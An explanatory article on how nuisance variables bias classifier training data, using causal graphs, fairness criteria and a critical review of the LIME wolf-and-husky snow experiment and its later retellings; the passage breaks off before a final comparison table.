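# Causal models of how bias enters training data, with the wolf, husky and snow example

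## What does it mean for training data to be biased by a nuisance variable?

A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories, and most classifiers today learn to do this from examples. A nuisance variable is anything that changes the classifier's input but should not affect its answer, such as the lighting in a photograph or the snow behind a wolf. Such a variable biases the training data when it happens to correlate with the right answer in the examples. The classifier can then score well by using the nuisance variable, but it fails when that correlation no longer holds. Computer scientists call this shortcut learning or reliance on a spurious correlation. Where the variable is a characteristic of a person, such as sex, research on algorithmic fairness uses much the same mathematics.

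### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised learning, a developer starts with n examples. Each consists of observed features X (the pixels of a photograph, say) and a label Y, the answer that somebody recorded. A loss function ℓ puts a number on each mistake. The learning algorithm then searches a family of candidate rules for the rule f with the lowest average loss:

(1/n) · ( ℓ(Y₁, f(X₁)) + … + ℓ(Yₙ, f(Xₙ)) )

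The winning rule's answer on a new case is the prediction, Ŷ = f(X). *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020) summarises the theory behind the procedure, which guarantees that, for a suitable family of rules, the winner does nearly as well on new cases as the best rule in the family, assuming the new cases follow the same distribution as the examples. Any bias in the examples passes into the predictions.

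The formula does not take into account why a feature predicts the label. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) calls this the core vulnerability of the method, because minimising average error exploits every association in the pooled data, whether or not it will last.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the pull can be. Suppose a yes-or-no label, with both answers equally common, and two cues. The cue that the developer has in mind points to the right answer in 80 per cent of the training examples, and a nuisance cue does so in 90 per cent. Their errors are unrelated. Where the cues agree, any sensible rule follows both. Where they disagree, the nuisance cue is right more often, so the lowest-error rule sides with it every time and in effect ignores the intended cue. That rule errs on 10 per cent of the examples, against 20 per cent for the rule the developer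 wanted. Now move both rules to a place where the nuisance cue is no better than a coin toss. The learned rule errs half the time, while the intended one still errs on 20 per cent. (The nuisance cue need not be the stronger one to do harm. When a rule weighs many graded cues together, a weak one also earns some weight if it adds information that the others lack.)

Developers normally hold back a random part of their data as a test set. This catches a rule that has only memorised its examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because a random split puts the same association into both parts. In the calculation above, the wrong rule would make 10 per cent errors on the test set and the right rule 20 per cent, so developers would choose the wrong one. *A Survey of Identification and Mitigation of Machine Learning Algorithmic Biases* (Risser, Picard and colleagues, 2022) likewise notes that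 such biases in images raise accuracy on both the training and test sets.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than random guessing on pictures that broke it, because it had learned location rather than shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Testing on pictures from the same source cannot distinguish these rules, and nothing in the data indicates that shape is the intended one. The network's design also matters. Geirhos and colleagues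 note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have learned the location shortcut.

The gap can be large in less artificial work. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, trained a model to predict which of two optimisation programs would do better on a given mathematical problem, using numerical descriptions of the problem. Both programs use only which of two candidate solutions is better, not by how much, so stretching the scale of the values unevenly while keeping their order changes the descriptions but not the true outcome. The model's R² (the share of variation it explains) was 0.85 on ordinary test problems and 0.23 on stretched ones. A second model, restricted to descriptions that stretching cannot change, scored 0.45 on both. A comparison on ordinary problems alone would therefore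 favour the first model, even though it does worse on stretched ones.

Tanaka and colleagues could design their test because they knew how the two programs worked, and therefore what should not matter. That knowledge has to come from outside the data, and researchers usually record it in a causal graph.

### Causal graphs and conditional independence

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences, and no route along the arrows leads back to its start. Take an example that Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, use. An online shop wants to predict whether customers will mark a product review as helpful. Perhaps people who review books are more upbeat than people who review clothing, and perhaps book buyers are also freer with their helpful votes. The graph is then

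positive tone ← product type → helpful votes

with no arrow between tone and votes. Product type is a common cause of both, and the association that it produces between them is confounding.

In a made-up example, 400 of 500 book reviews are positive, and readers find 80 per cent of both the positive and the negative ones helpful. Of 500 clothing reviews, 200 are positive, and readers find 40 per cent of either kind helpful. Tone makes no difference within either product type. In the pooled reviews, however, 400 of the 600 positive ones are helpful (67 per cent), compared with 200 of the 400 negative ones (50 per cent). A classifier trained on the pooled reviews without the product type would learn to rate positive reviews as more helpful.

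Two variables A and B are independent, written A ⊥ B, when learning the value of B leaves the probabilities of A as they were. They are conditionally independent given C, written A ⊥ B | C, when this holds once one already knows C:

P(A = a | B = b, C = c) = P(A = a | C = c) for all values a, b and c.

In the shop, tone and votes are dependent, but they are independent given product type. Product type is their common cause, and holding a common cause fixed removes the association it created.

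With a common effect the reverse happens. Windows on Theory's *Causality and Fairness* (2021) works through a case in which two unrelated illnesses each send people to hospital and nothing else does:

illness A → hospital ← illness B

Suppose illnesses A and B each affect one person in ten, independently. Among 1,000 people, 100 have A, 100 have B, and 10 have both. The hospital holds the 190 people who have at least one of the illnesses, and 100 of them, or 53 per cent, have A. Among the patients with B, only 10 per cent have A. Among those without B, 100 per cent do, since every patient has at least one illness. The illnesses are independent in the population, but within the hospital having one is strong evidence against having the other. So independence does not imply conditional independence, and the shop example shows that conditional independence does not imply independence either.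 A claim that a prediction is "independent of" some variable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what is held fixed.

The hospital also illustrates selection, because collecting data there conditions on a variable even if the researcher never decides to. Veitch and colleagues give an example closer to machine learning. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do. Horror is then associated with high ratings in the dataset, even if it is not among films in general. Selection can also remove an association. If the shop had kept only its book reviews, its data would have shown no link between tone and votes.

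*Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (Baer, Gilbert and Wells, 2019) gives a general rule for larger graphs. Two variables are conditionally independent if every path between them is blocked, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. Holding a variable fixed blocks a path if the variable is a common cause on that path or a link in a chain such as A → C → B. A common effect blocks its path unless it, or any variable further downstream of it, is held fixed.

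The rule can guarantee that two variables are independent, but not that they are dependent. An open path usually makes them dependent, but influences along two open paths can cancel. In an example by Baer and colleagues, one variable raises another by six units along one path and lowers it by six along the other, so the two are independent. Such exact cancellation is unusual unless somebody arranges it, so most authors assume it doesn't occur.

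Confounding and selection matter for classifiers because both can change while the causes stay the same. The shop may sell few books this year and many the next. A film service may train on much-reviewed films and then have to rate all films. Such an association between a feature and the label is called a spurious correlation, because it holds in the training data but we shouldn't expect it to hold in use. Tanaka and colleagues define this formally by splitting the features X into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part carries information about Y that the core part lacks, but in use the spurious part is independent of Y given the core part. The definition is exact, but applying it requires judging where the classifier will be used, and Veitch and colleagues say that the analyst has to decide case by case which dependencies count as spurious.

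### Nuisance variables and protected attributes

Del Barrio and colleagues use the same symbol, S, for both snow and sex. S is information about the observations X that should not be used to predict Y. Risser and colleagues add that the reason for excluding it may be ethical, legal or technical. Before either paper, Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) used a single letter for a "sensitive or nuisance variable" and a single method to remove it from data in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*. They tested the method on credit ratings and product reviews.

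The shared symbol makes sense because a statement such as Ŷ ⊥ S constrains the predictions in the same way whether S records the weather or a person's race, and whatever the reason for the constraint. A technique for one can therefore be used for the other. According to *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), a standard requirement in robustness research becomes a known fairness criterion when a protected attribute replaces the "environment" that an example came from. Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, likewise uses one variable to stand for a protected group, a spurious feature or the source of the data.

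Developers exclude a nuisance variable, such as snow, because its link with the label may not hold in new settings. Removing it should make the classifier more accurate in those settings, which they can test. Society excludes a protected attribute, such as sex, for legal or moral reasons. These reasons apply even if the link is stable and using the attribute would improve accuracy indefinitely, so accuracy on new data cannot settle whether to exclude it.

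A variable can fit both descriptions. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists gender and race alongside image backgrounds as features that models use as shortcuts. The paper notes that these models may have high average accuracy but perform unacceptably badly on some subgroups.

Deleting S from the inputs is not enough in either case. Baer and colleagues point out that postcode, use of language and school grades all partly reveal a person's sensitive characteristics. In a photograph, snow is a pattern spread over many pixels, so there is no column to delete.

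Notation varies between authors. Baer, Risser and Mehta write A where del Barrio and colleagues write S. Veitch and colleagues write Z, and use S for the event that an example gets into the dataset, so the two uses of S are easy to confuse. Two starred symbols stand for unobserved quantities. The fair attributes X* are the undistorted features on which the label depends, such as the animal's own anatomy. The fair target Y* is the correct answer, and the recorded label Y may be a biased version of it.

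### Statistical parity and equalized odds

Two conditions on the prediction recur throughout this literature. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group (Ŷ ⊥ S). Equalized odds requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group among cases with the same label (Ŷ ⊥ S | Y).

Suppose a model predicts which of 200 students will pass an exam, and all of them then take it. The students are in two groups of 100, S = 0 and S = 1.

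| Group | Result (Y) | Students | Forecast to pass (Ŷ = 1) | Forecast to fail (Ŷ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = 0 | passed | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| S = 0 | failed | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| S = 1 | passed | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| S = 1 | failed | 60 | 12 | 48 |

Among students who passed, the model correctly predicted a pass for 48 of 60 in the first group and 32 of 40 in the second, or 80 per cent of each. Among those who failed, it wrongly predicted a pass for 8 of 40 in the first group and 12 of 60 in the second, or 20 per cent of each. The model satisfies equalized odds because these rates are the same in both groups. It violates statistical parity because it predicted a pass for 56 of the 100 students in the first group and 44 of the 100 in the second.

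The gap of 12 points follows from the pass rates. With equal error rates, the share of each group that the model expects to pass is

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s) = 0.8 · P(Y = 1 | S = s) + 0.2 · P(Y = 0 | S = s),

so a difference of 20 points in pass rates becomes a difference of 0.6 × 20 = 12 points in forecasts. Del Barrio and colleagues use this identity to show that, for a yes-or-no label, the two conditions cannot both hold if the label depends on S and the prediction depends on the label. To reach parity here, the model would have to forecast a pass for 12 more students with S = 1. Only 8 students who passed remain among those it had forecast to fail, so at least 4 of the extra forecasts would be wrong.

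A perfectly accurate model would predict 60 passes in one group and 40 in the other, which satisfies equalized odds but violates statistical parity. Baer and colleagues report that Hardt and colleagues counted this against parity when they proposed equalized odds in 2016. Hardt and colleagues also objected that an institution can meet parity by choosing qualified people from one group and random people from the other, as long as the percentages match. Their preference for equalized odds assumes that the recorded label Y is the correct answer.

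## What did the wolf and husky experiment show?

The best-known example of a classifier using snow to recognise wolves comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). The researchers deliberately created this fault by training the classifier on photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They wanted to find out whether people would notice the fault, and whether LIME, their new method for explaining a classifier's predictions, would help. More people noticed it after seeing LIME's explanations. Writers often cite the experiment as evidence that classifiers go wrong in this way by accident, but it can't support that claim.

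### A classifier built to fail

Ribeiro and colleagues hand-picked the 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. Snow (S) and the label (Y) therefore coincided exactly, and no independence test on those photographs could have distinguished them.

The researchers did not train a neural network on the photographs. They passed each one through the early part of Inception, an image-recognition network that Google had already trained, and took the numbers that came out of its first max-pooling layer. (Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.) Layers this early mostly respond to edges, colours and textures at particular places in the picture, not to whole animals. On these numbers, h₁ to hₘ, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which gives each number a weight, adds everything up and turns the sum into a probability:

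P(wolf | photograph) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁h₁ + … + wₘhₘ))

Training adjusted only the weights w and the constant b, leaving Inception unchanged. Each photograph yields many thousands of numbers, and there were only 20 examples, so a rule of this form can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, and in many different ways. Snow is a large, bright area, so it was probably among the easiest cues to learn.

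Ribeiro and colleagues then ran the classifier on 60 more photographs. It predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. They write that they "trained this bad classifier intentionally". Their paper does not report the classifier's accuracy on the 60 photographs or how many showed each animal against each background. The words "light background" suggest that the classifier was responding to brightness low in the picture, which snow produces, rather than to snow itself.

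### How LIME explains a prediction

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It treats the classifier as a black box, so it needs only the classifier's answers and not its inner workings. To explain why a classifier f gave a photograph x a certain probability of being a wolf, it goes through these steps:

1. An image-processing algorithm cuts the photograph into patches of similar, adjoining pixels. A list of ones and zeros, z′, records which patches are visible, so the original photograph is all ones.
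2. LIME makes many altered copies. For each copy it draws at random how many patches to keep and which ones, and paints over the rest.
3. The classifier runs on every copy z and returns a probability f(z).
4. Each copy gets a weight π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Copies close to the original count for more.
5. LIME fits a linear model g(z′), which adds up one number for each visible patch. It looks for the numbers that make the sum of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² over all copies as small as possible, while allowing only a limited number of patches to have a number other than zero.
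6. The patches with the largest positive numbers are the explanation, and LIME displays them with the rest of the picture greyed out.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a photograph has three patches (trees, animal and snow) and that the classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 when the snow is visible and 0.2 when it isn't. The three patches can be shown or hidden in eight combinations. A linear model with a constant of 0.2, a weight of 0.7 on the snow and weights of zero on the trees and the animal matches all eight probabilities exactly, so LIME would display the snow.

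The result holds only for images close to the photograph. The classifier may depend on different features in other images, which is why the method's name includes the word "local". Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that a list of visible and hidden patches can't explain some behaviour, such as a classifier labelling sepia-toned pictures "retro".

### What the students noticed

The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. Eight predictions were right. The two errors were a wolf without snow, which the classifier called a husky, and a husky in snow, which it called a wolf. In all ten pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow and "husky" if there was none.

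The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority vote whether each student had named snow, the background or something equivalent.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
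|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Before seeing the explanations, 17 students already distrusted the classifier and 12 suspected it was relying on snow, although all of them had other guesses as well. Afterwards, they were much more certain about the snow. Three students still trusted the classifier and only two failed to name snow, so at least one student recognized the fault but still trusted the classifier.

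The paper reports totals rather than each student's change of mind, which limits what one can calculate. In the least favourable case for snow, 15 students started mentioning it and two stopped. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 400 tries. The evidence on trust is weaker. Under the same assumption, the chance of a split at least as uneven is one in 64 if seven students lost trust and none gained it, but about one in eleven if ten lost it and three gained it.

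The experiment also had no comparison group. Students may reconsider their answers just because they are asked the same question twice, and a second group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations would have shown how large that effect was. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small. They also gave the students an easy case, with one large, visible cue and two revealing mistakes among ten pictures. I expect explanations would help less with a subtler shortcut, but the experiment didn't test one.

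### Does painting over snow hide it?

In a separate test on book and DVD reviews, Ribeiro and colleagues used classifiers that relied on at most ten known words per review, and LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those words. Text is easier to handle than images, though, because LIME can delete a word. An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so LIME has to fill a hidden patch with other pixel values.

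Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI*, object to how LIME fills in hidden patches. If it paints a patch of snow in the patch's own average colour, the result is off-white and still looks like snow. They conclude that this casts doubt on the explanations in the wolf and husky experiment.

Sokol and Flach did not have the wolf and husky classifier, so they tested the effect of filling in patches of a picture on Inception v3, a later version of Google's network. It gave one photograph an 84 per cent probability of showing an Eskimo dog. They cut the photograph into 11 patches and painted over all but one. When they filled each patch with its average colour, the probability fell only to 78 per cent. It fell to 56 per cent when each patch got its own random colour, which left the outlines visible, and to 15 per cent with black. They then compared eleven ways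 of filling patches on photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, cutting each picture into between 5 and 40 patches. Average colour hid the least information, and it hid less as the number of patches rose, because small patches tend to be nearly uniform in colour already.

This is a real weakness, but it makes LIME miss the snow. In the three-patch example, suppose the classifier still returns 0.85 after LIME has "hidden" the snow. The weight on the snow then drops from 0.7 to 0.05. Sokol and Flach likewise expect LIME to overlook the change in probability. It is hard to see how the weakness could have produced explanations after which 25 of 27 students named snow, though it could still have distorted the ranking of the other patches.

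It isn't clear that the experiment had this fault, either. Sokol and Flach say that LIME fills patches with their average colour, but the 2016 paper describes the hidden patches as "grayed out". A flat grey would at least have changed the brightness of the snow.

The 60 further photographs are the better evidence about the classifier because they were unaltered. If its predictions followed the light ground in those pictures, that finding stands even if every LIME explanation was poor. The evidence is still incomplete, because pictures taken in snow may also differ in lighting or in how far away the animal is, and the paper has no pairs showing the same animal on two backgrounds.

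### A partial reproduction

*Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME* (van Busschbach, 2023), a bachelor's thesis at Utrecht University, rebuilt the classifier and the explanations but did not repeat the test on people. The original photographs were not available, so the thesis used 30 new ones from Google Images, 20 for training and 10 for testing, with snow under every wolf and under none of the huskies. It also left out Inception and fitted the logistic regression directly to the pixels' colour values.

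This classifier got 7 of the 10 test photographs right. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in six. Snow still matched the label in every test photograph, so the classifier also failed to follow the snow in the three it got wrong. It had learned a rougher version of whatever the 2016 classifier learned.

The thesis then explained three predictions:

- **A wolf in snow**, which the classifier called a wolf. LIME highlighted white ground and also the wolf's brown leg. All the wolves were brown, and most of the wolf photographs had some part of the animal in about that place, so the classifier may have picked up a second accidental cue.
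- **A husky in snow**, which it called a wolf, as in the original experiment. The highlighted patches were mostly snow, including a white patch in the upper left.
- **A husky without snow**, which it called a husky. Every patch got a weight of zero, so LIME highlighted nothing.

The blank result has a simple cause. Painting patches grey never adds white to a picture, so the classifier answered "husky" for every altered copy, and the linear model had no variation to explain. LIME can hide what is in a photograph, but it can't add what is missing, which makes it poorly suited to showing that a prediction depended on the absence of snow. (The thesis fed LIME the classifier's yes-or-no answers. Probabilities might have registered smaller changes.)

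The explanations also shifted a little with the random seed, and changing the fill from grey to black changed which patches ranked highest. The snow was still recognisable in the explanations each time, but van Busschbach concludes that LIME is too unstable to find more nuanced biases. Some of that instability may come from the reimplementation. According to the thesis, it weighted each altered copy in proportion to its distance from the original, whereas LIME gives closer copies more weight.

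### How the story changed in the retelling

Later accounts tend to omit that the researchers deliberately built in the flaw. Risser and colleagues present the case as a typical example of undesired bias in image analysis, saying that the researchers "trained a neural network" that relied on snow despite its "reasonable accuracy". *Explanation of Unintended Radiated Emission Classification via LIME* (2020), a paper on recognising electronic devices by their stray emissions, says the classifier did extremely well on its training data but "performed poorly when used in practice". Even a University of California, Irvine account of a talk by Singh, who co-wrote the original study, says a student built a classifier that "seemed to work—at first", although the wording may be the reporter's.

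Nobody put the classifier into practice. The 2016 paper reports no overall accuracy that would justify calling the classifier reasonable, only that it was right on eight of the ten pictures chosen for the students. Calling it a neural network is a more understandable mistake, since Ribeiro and colleagues themselves mistakenly write of a pattern "the neural network was using". But the part that learned from wolves and huskies was a logistic regression, so the experiment doesn't show that a deep network trained on the photographs from start to finish would have relied on snow.

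Risser and colleagues also list the snowy background among confounding variables. That may be right for wolf photographs in general, if people tend to photograph wolves in snowy places. In these 20 photographs, the association between wolves and snow came from selection, because the experimenters chose only wolves with snow behind them and only huskies without it.

The experiment supports the claims that a simple classifier can rely on the background when background and label coincide in the training set, and that explanations helped a small group of trained people notice this. It doesn't estimate how often such shortcuts arise when nobody arranges them, and evidence that real systems use background cues has to come from other sources.

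The same 2016 paper has a less famous example, in which nobody planted the shortcut. The researchers trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in 20 Newsgroups, a widely used collection of online discussions. It scored 94 per cent on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the two subjects, with equal numbers of each, the classifier scored 57.3 per cent. When the researchers removed many of the words that would not carry over to other text and retrained it, its score fell to 88.6 per cent on the newsgroup test but rose to 69 per cent on the web pages.

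## How does a causal model with hidden fair attributes describe the snow problem?

Del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes use the wolf photographs to illustrate a causal model in which a nuisance variable distorts the classifier's input but does not affect the correct label. They took the model from a 2019 paper by Serrurier, Loubes and Pauwels. It describes well how a photograph mixes the animal with its surroundings, but it explains less well why the surroundings should predict the animal. The two independence conditions that del Barrio and colleagues attach to the model are also harder to satisfy together than they look.

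### Three arrows and two conditions

Here S is the snow, X the photograph, Y the recorded species and X* the animal's anatomy. Del Barrio and colleagues describe X as a biased version of X*, and Y as depending only on X*. That amounts to three arrows:

- **X* → X.** The animal's anatomy affects the photograph.
- **S → X.** Snow affects the photograph too. It brightens the ground and may hide the paws.
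- **X* → Y.** Anatomy determines which species the annotator records.

Drawn in one line, the graph is

S → X ← X* → Y

There is no arrow from S to Y, because putting snow under a dog doesn't turn it into a wolf. Del Barrio and colleagues then say that learning from X introduces bias, while fairness requires

X* ⊥ S | Y and Y ⊥ S | X*.

The left-hand condition means that, within one species, the background gives no information about an animal's anatomy. The right-hand condition means that, once the anatomy is known, the background gives no further information about the species. The review adds that neither X nor Y is independent of S. Gordaliza Pastor's doctoral thesis, *Fair Learning*, which includes the review as a chapter, repeats the conditions and the remark.

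The remark connects the model to shortcuts, because if Y were independent of S, snow alone would not help a classifier predict the species.

Nobody can check either condition on an ordinary dataset, since both involve the unobserved X*. But together they have a consequence that one can derive algebraically.

### Can both conditions hold at once?

Take a background s, an anatomy x* and a species y. The probability of finding x* and y together against that background can be factored in two ways:

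p(y | s) · p(x* | y, s) = p(x* | s) · p(y | x*, s)

The condition X* ⊥ S | Y removes s from the second factor on the left, and Y ⊥ S | X* removes it from the second factor on the right:

p(y | s) · p(x* | y) = p(x* | s) · p(y | x*)

The same factoring without any background gives p(y) · p(x* | y) = p(x*) · p(y | x*). Dividing one equation by the other, which is allowed whenever x* and y can occur together, leaves

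p(y | s) / p(y) = p(x* | s) / p(x*).

Each side is how common something is against background s divided by how common it is overall. The left side depends only on the species and the right side only on the anatomy.

Suppose wolves make up half of all the photographs but 90 per cent of those with snow. The ratio for wolves is then 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and for dogs it is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. Every anatomy a wolf can have must therefore be 1.8 times as common in snow as overall, and every anatomy a dog can have must be 0.2 times as common. A combination of muzzle, coat and build that either animal can have would need both ratios at once, which is impossible.

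The general result follows in the same way. If every anatomy can occur with every label, the ratio p(y | s) / p(y) must be the same number for all labels. Both p(y | s) and p(y) add up to 1 over the labels, so that number is 1. Then p(y | s) = p(y), and Y is independent of S, which contradicts the remark. (Probability theorists know this as the intersection property of conditional independence.)

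Y ⊥ S | X* holds if no anatomy belongs to both species, because the anatomy X* then determines the species Y completely and knowing the background S adds nothing. For a yes-or-no label that depends on S, this is the only way the condition can hold. With three or more labels, two can share an anatomy if every background raises or lowers the probability of both in the same proportion.

For wolves and dogs the assumption is reasonable, leaving hybrids aside, but labelling errors can break it, because Y is the label an annotator recorded. Suppose annotators mislabel 2 per cent of the animals at random. Every anatomy can then occur with either label, so at least one of the conditions must fail if snow still predicts the label. In this case X* ⊥ S | Y fails, because an animal labelled "wolf" is more likely to be a mislabelled dog if it stands on bare ground. The background therefore gives information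 about anatomy even among animals with the same label.

Even with perfect labels, X* ⊥ S | Y holds only if wolves in snow have the same build and coloring as wolves elsewhere. It fails if wolves in snowy regions are paler or heavier.

*Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* makes the deterministic assumption that each person's hidden features z completely determine the target y. The classifier gets x = o(z, g, u), where o is an observation function, g is the person's group and u is random noise. In the terms used here, z is X* and g is S. In the paper's example, z is a student's knowledge of several subjects and y is the score in an entrance exam that combines them. The observed features are other exam scores, the name of the school and letters of recommendation, and the last two may reveal the student's group. An actual exam score also depends on luck, so the assumption fits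 the student example less well than the wolf example.

### Distortion alone doesn't create a shortcut

If anatomy does settle the species, both fairness conditions hold, but snow still doesn't predict "wolf" in the three-arrow graph. The only path between S and Y is blocked at X, a common effect, so S is independent of both X* and Y. The remark that Y depends on S is therefore false. If half of all the animals are wolves, then half of the animals in snow are wolves too, and a rule that called every animal in snow a wolf would be no more accurate than random guessing.

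Distortion can also do a different kind of harm. Suppose a classifier's only input is the overall brightness of the picture. Wolves have pale coats, which add 1 to the brightness, and dogs have dark coats, which add nothing. Snow also adds 1, and half the animals of each species are standing in it.

| Animal | Background | Brightness (X) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | bare ground | 0 |
| Dog | snow | 1 |
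| Wolf | bare ground | 1 |
| Wolf | snow | 2 |

With equal numbers in each row, no rule can get more than 75 per cent right, because dogs in snow look the same as wolves on bare ground. A rule that treats a brightness of 1 as "wolf" gets every dog in snow wrong, while one that treats it as "dog" gets every wolf on bare ground wrong. Either rule predicts "wolf" 50 percentage points more often in snow than on bare ground, although wolves are equally common in both.

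If this classifier also had the snow, S, as an input, it could subtract the snow's contribution and get every answer right. Among pictures with a brightness of 1, snow indicates a dog. This is the same pattern as the two illnesses in the hospital, with X as the common effect. So when the problem is pure distortion, leaving S out of the classifier's inputs can be the wrong remedy.

A photograph contains much more than its total brightness, and a network can usually tell a pale coat from pale ground. Still, real data can be distorted in this way. Loubes and Risser (2021), in *(Deep) Machine Learning Algorithms Bias & Explainability Challenges for Regulation*, describe how a bluish shade on about 3 per cent of the 27,000 satellite images in EuroSAT makes it harder for a classifier to tell roads from rivers. Risser and colleagues attribute the shade to automatic image processing. It presumably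 makes a road look like water, and could do so even if it were equally common in images of roads and rivers.

Gordaliza Pastor's thesis also sketches, for future work, a model in which groups differ only through distortion. Every observation starts as a draw η from one distribution that all groups share. A warping function that depends on the group then turns η into the observed X. Applying the inverse function φ repairs the data by recovering η = φ(X). Since η has the same distribution in every group, a label that depended only on η would be independent of S. The model therefore suits a tinted satellite picture or a badly calibrated instrument, but it suits the wolf problem poorly because most of the animals in snow are wolves and most of those without snow are dogs. Forcing the two sets of pictures into one distribution would remove some of the anatomical differences along with the snow.

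### Where the link between animals and snow comes from

For snow to act as a shortcut, something has to connect S with X* or Y outside the photograph. Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, start from the same three arrows and add a fourth, from X* to S, which exists only in the training data. (They write S for the signal, which is X* here, and B for the bias variable, which is S here.) The extra arrow makes the nuisance variable and the label dependent in training, but they are independent in use, where the arrow is absent.

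Their own example is a set of cat and dog pictures in which all the dogs have bright fur and all the cats have dark fur. They justify the arrow's direction by how people assemble a dataset. People include a picture because it shows a cat or a dog, and they would accept an imbalance in fur colour rather than badly distort the ratio of cats to dogs to correct it. So, they argue, the signal (cat or dog) influences the nuisance variable (fur colour) through the making of the dataset, not the other way round.

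Choosing pictures is a form of selection and doesn't change any animal's fur, so the arrow is shorthand for the effect of that selection. The arrow applies more literally to two other cases from Reimers and colleagues. The first is a camera system that warns drivers of aquaplaning. Filming on a flooded road is dangerous, so the developers film those conditions at a special facility, which means the standing water determines the background. The second is a classifier for skin lesions. Dermatologists sometimes draw a scale next to a lesion they suspect is malignant, so the lesion's appearance causes the scale.

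Confounding is another possible source. A region's climate affects both which animals live there and whether there is snow, so a photographer who travels around and takes pictures of everything will still photograph most of the wolves in snow. Or a collector may search directly for "wolf in snow" and "dog on grass", as Ribeiro and colleagues in effect did when they chose their 20 training photographs. These mechanisms could produce identical tables of species against background, but they imply different independence conditions. The path rule gives the following results for each graph.

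| What links animal and snow | Does snow predict the label? | Is anatomy independent of snow within each label? | Is the label independent of snow given anatomy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (distortion only) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anatomy influences the background | Yes | Not in general | Yes |
| Climate influences anatomy and snow | Yes | Not in general | Yes |
| A collector selects by label and background | Yes | Yes | Only if anatomy settles the label |

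The skin lesion example shows why the second row has a "not in general". Among malignant lesions, the ones that look alarming are more likely to have a scale beside them. Appearance and scale therefore remain associated when the label is fixed, so X* ⊥ S | Y fails. The condition also fails in the snow example if climate affects the animals' coats as well as the mix of species.

The last row has the opposite weakness. A collector who looks only at the label and the background ignores all other anatomical detail, so X* ⊥ S | Y holds. But the collector's choices make the label and the snow dependent, and they remain dependent given the anatomy unless the anatomy determines the label.

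Both conditions can therefore hold alongside a real shortcut only if anatomy determines the label and whatever links the animals to the snow depends on species alone. Hand-picked photographs of correctly identified wolves and huskies come close to this. In their mathematical treatment, Reimers and colleagues get the same result by assuming that the signal is a single number and the label is a fixed multiple of it, so the signal can be calculated from the label. A label such as "dog" reveals much less about a particular animal's anatomy.

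Published accounts use different terms for the link between snow and species. Loubes and Risser call the snow the confounding variable, hidden because the database doesn't encode it. But a confounder would have to influence the animal's species, and snow doesn't. Climate could be a confounder, but there may be none if somebody chose the photographs for their backgrounds.

Anybody can see the snow in the pictures, but it is hidden in the dataset, which has no column for it. Del Barrio and colleagues assume that S is observed, but without that column a developer can't count how often snow and wolves appear together. X* is hidden in a stronger sense, because tagging every background still wouldn't supply it.

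Risser and colleagues mention both confounding and selection as sources of bias, but their formula for the wolf and husky case is hard to accept. They write the bias as a difference between the distribution of Y given X and S and its distribution given X alone, which means that Y ⊥ S | X fails. When the snow is plainly visible, though, the photograph X already determines S. Adding S to X then changes nothing, so Y ⊥ S | X holds even in the dataset that has the shortcut. The classifier can exploit the unconditional dependence between Y and S. Their formula does fit the brightness example, in which snow predicts nothing by itself but helps to interpret X.

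### An example with 1,000 photographs

This example uses invented numbers to compare the shortcut with the intended rule. The training set has 500 wolves and 500 dogs, with snow behind 450 of the wolves and 50 of the dogs. A classifier can extract two cues from each photograph, the presence of snow and the animal's anatomy. Its reading of the anatomy gives the right species 85 per cent of the time, whatever the background.

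The snow rule answers "wolf" when there is snow and "dog" otherwise. The anatomy rule follows the anatomy cue. Their accuracy in three settings, each with equal numbers of wolves and dogs, is as follows:

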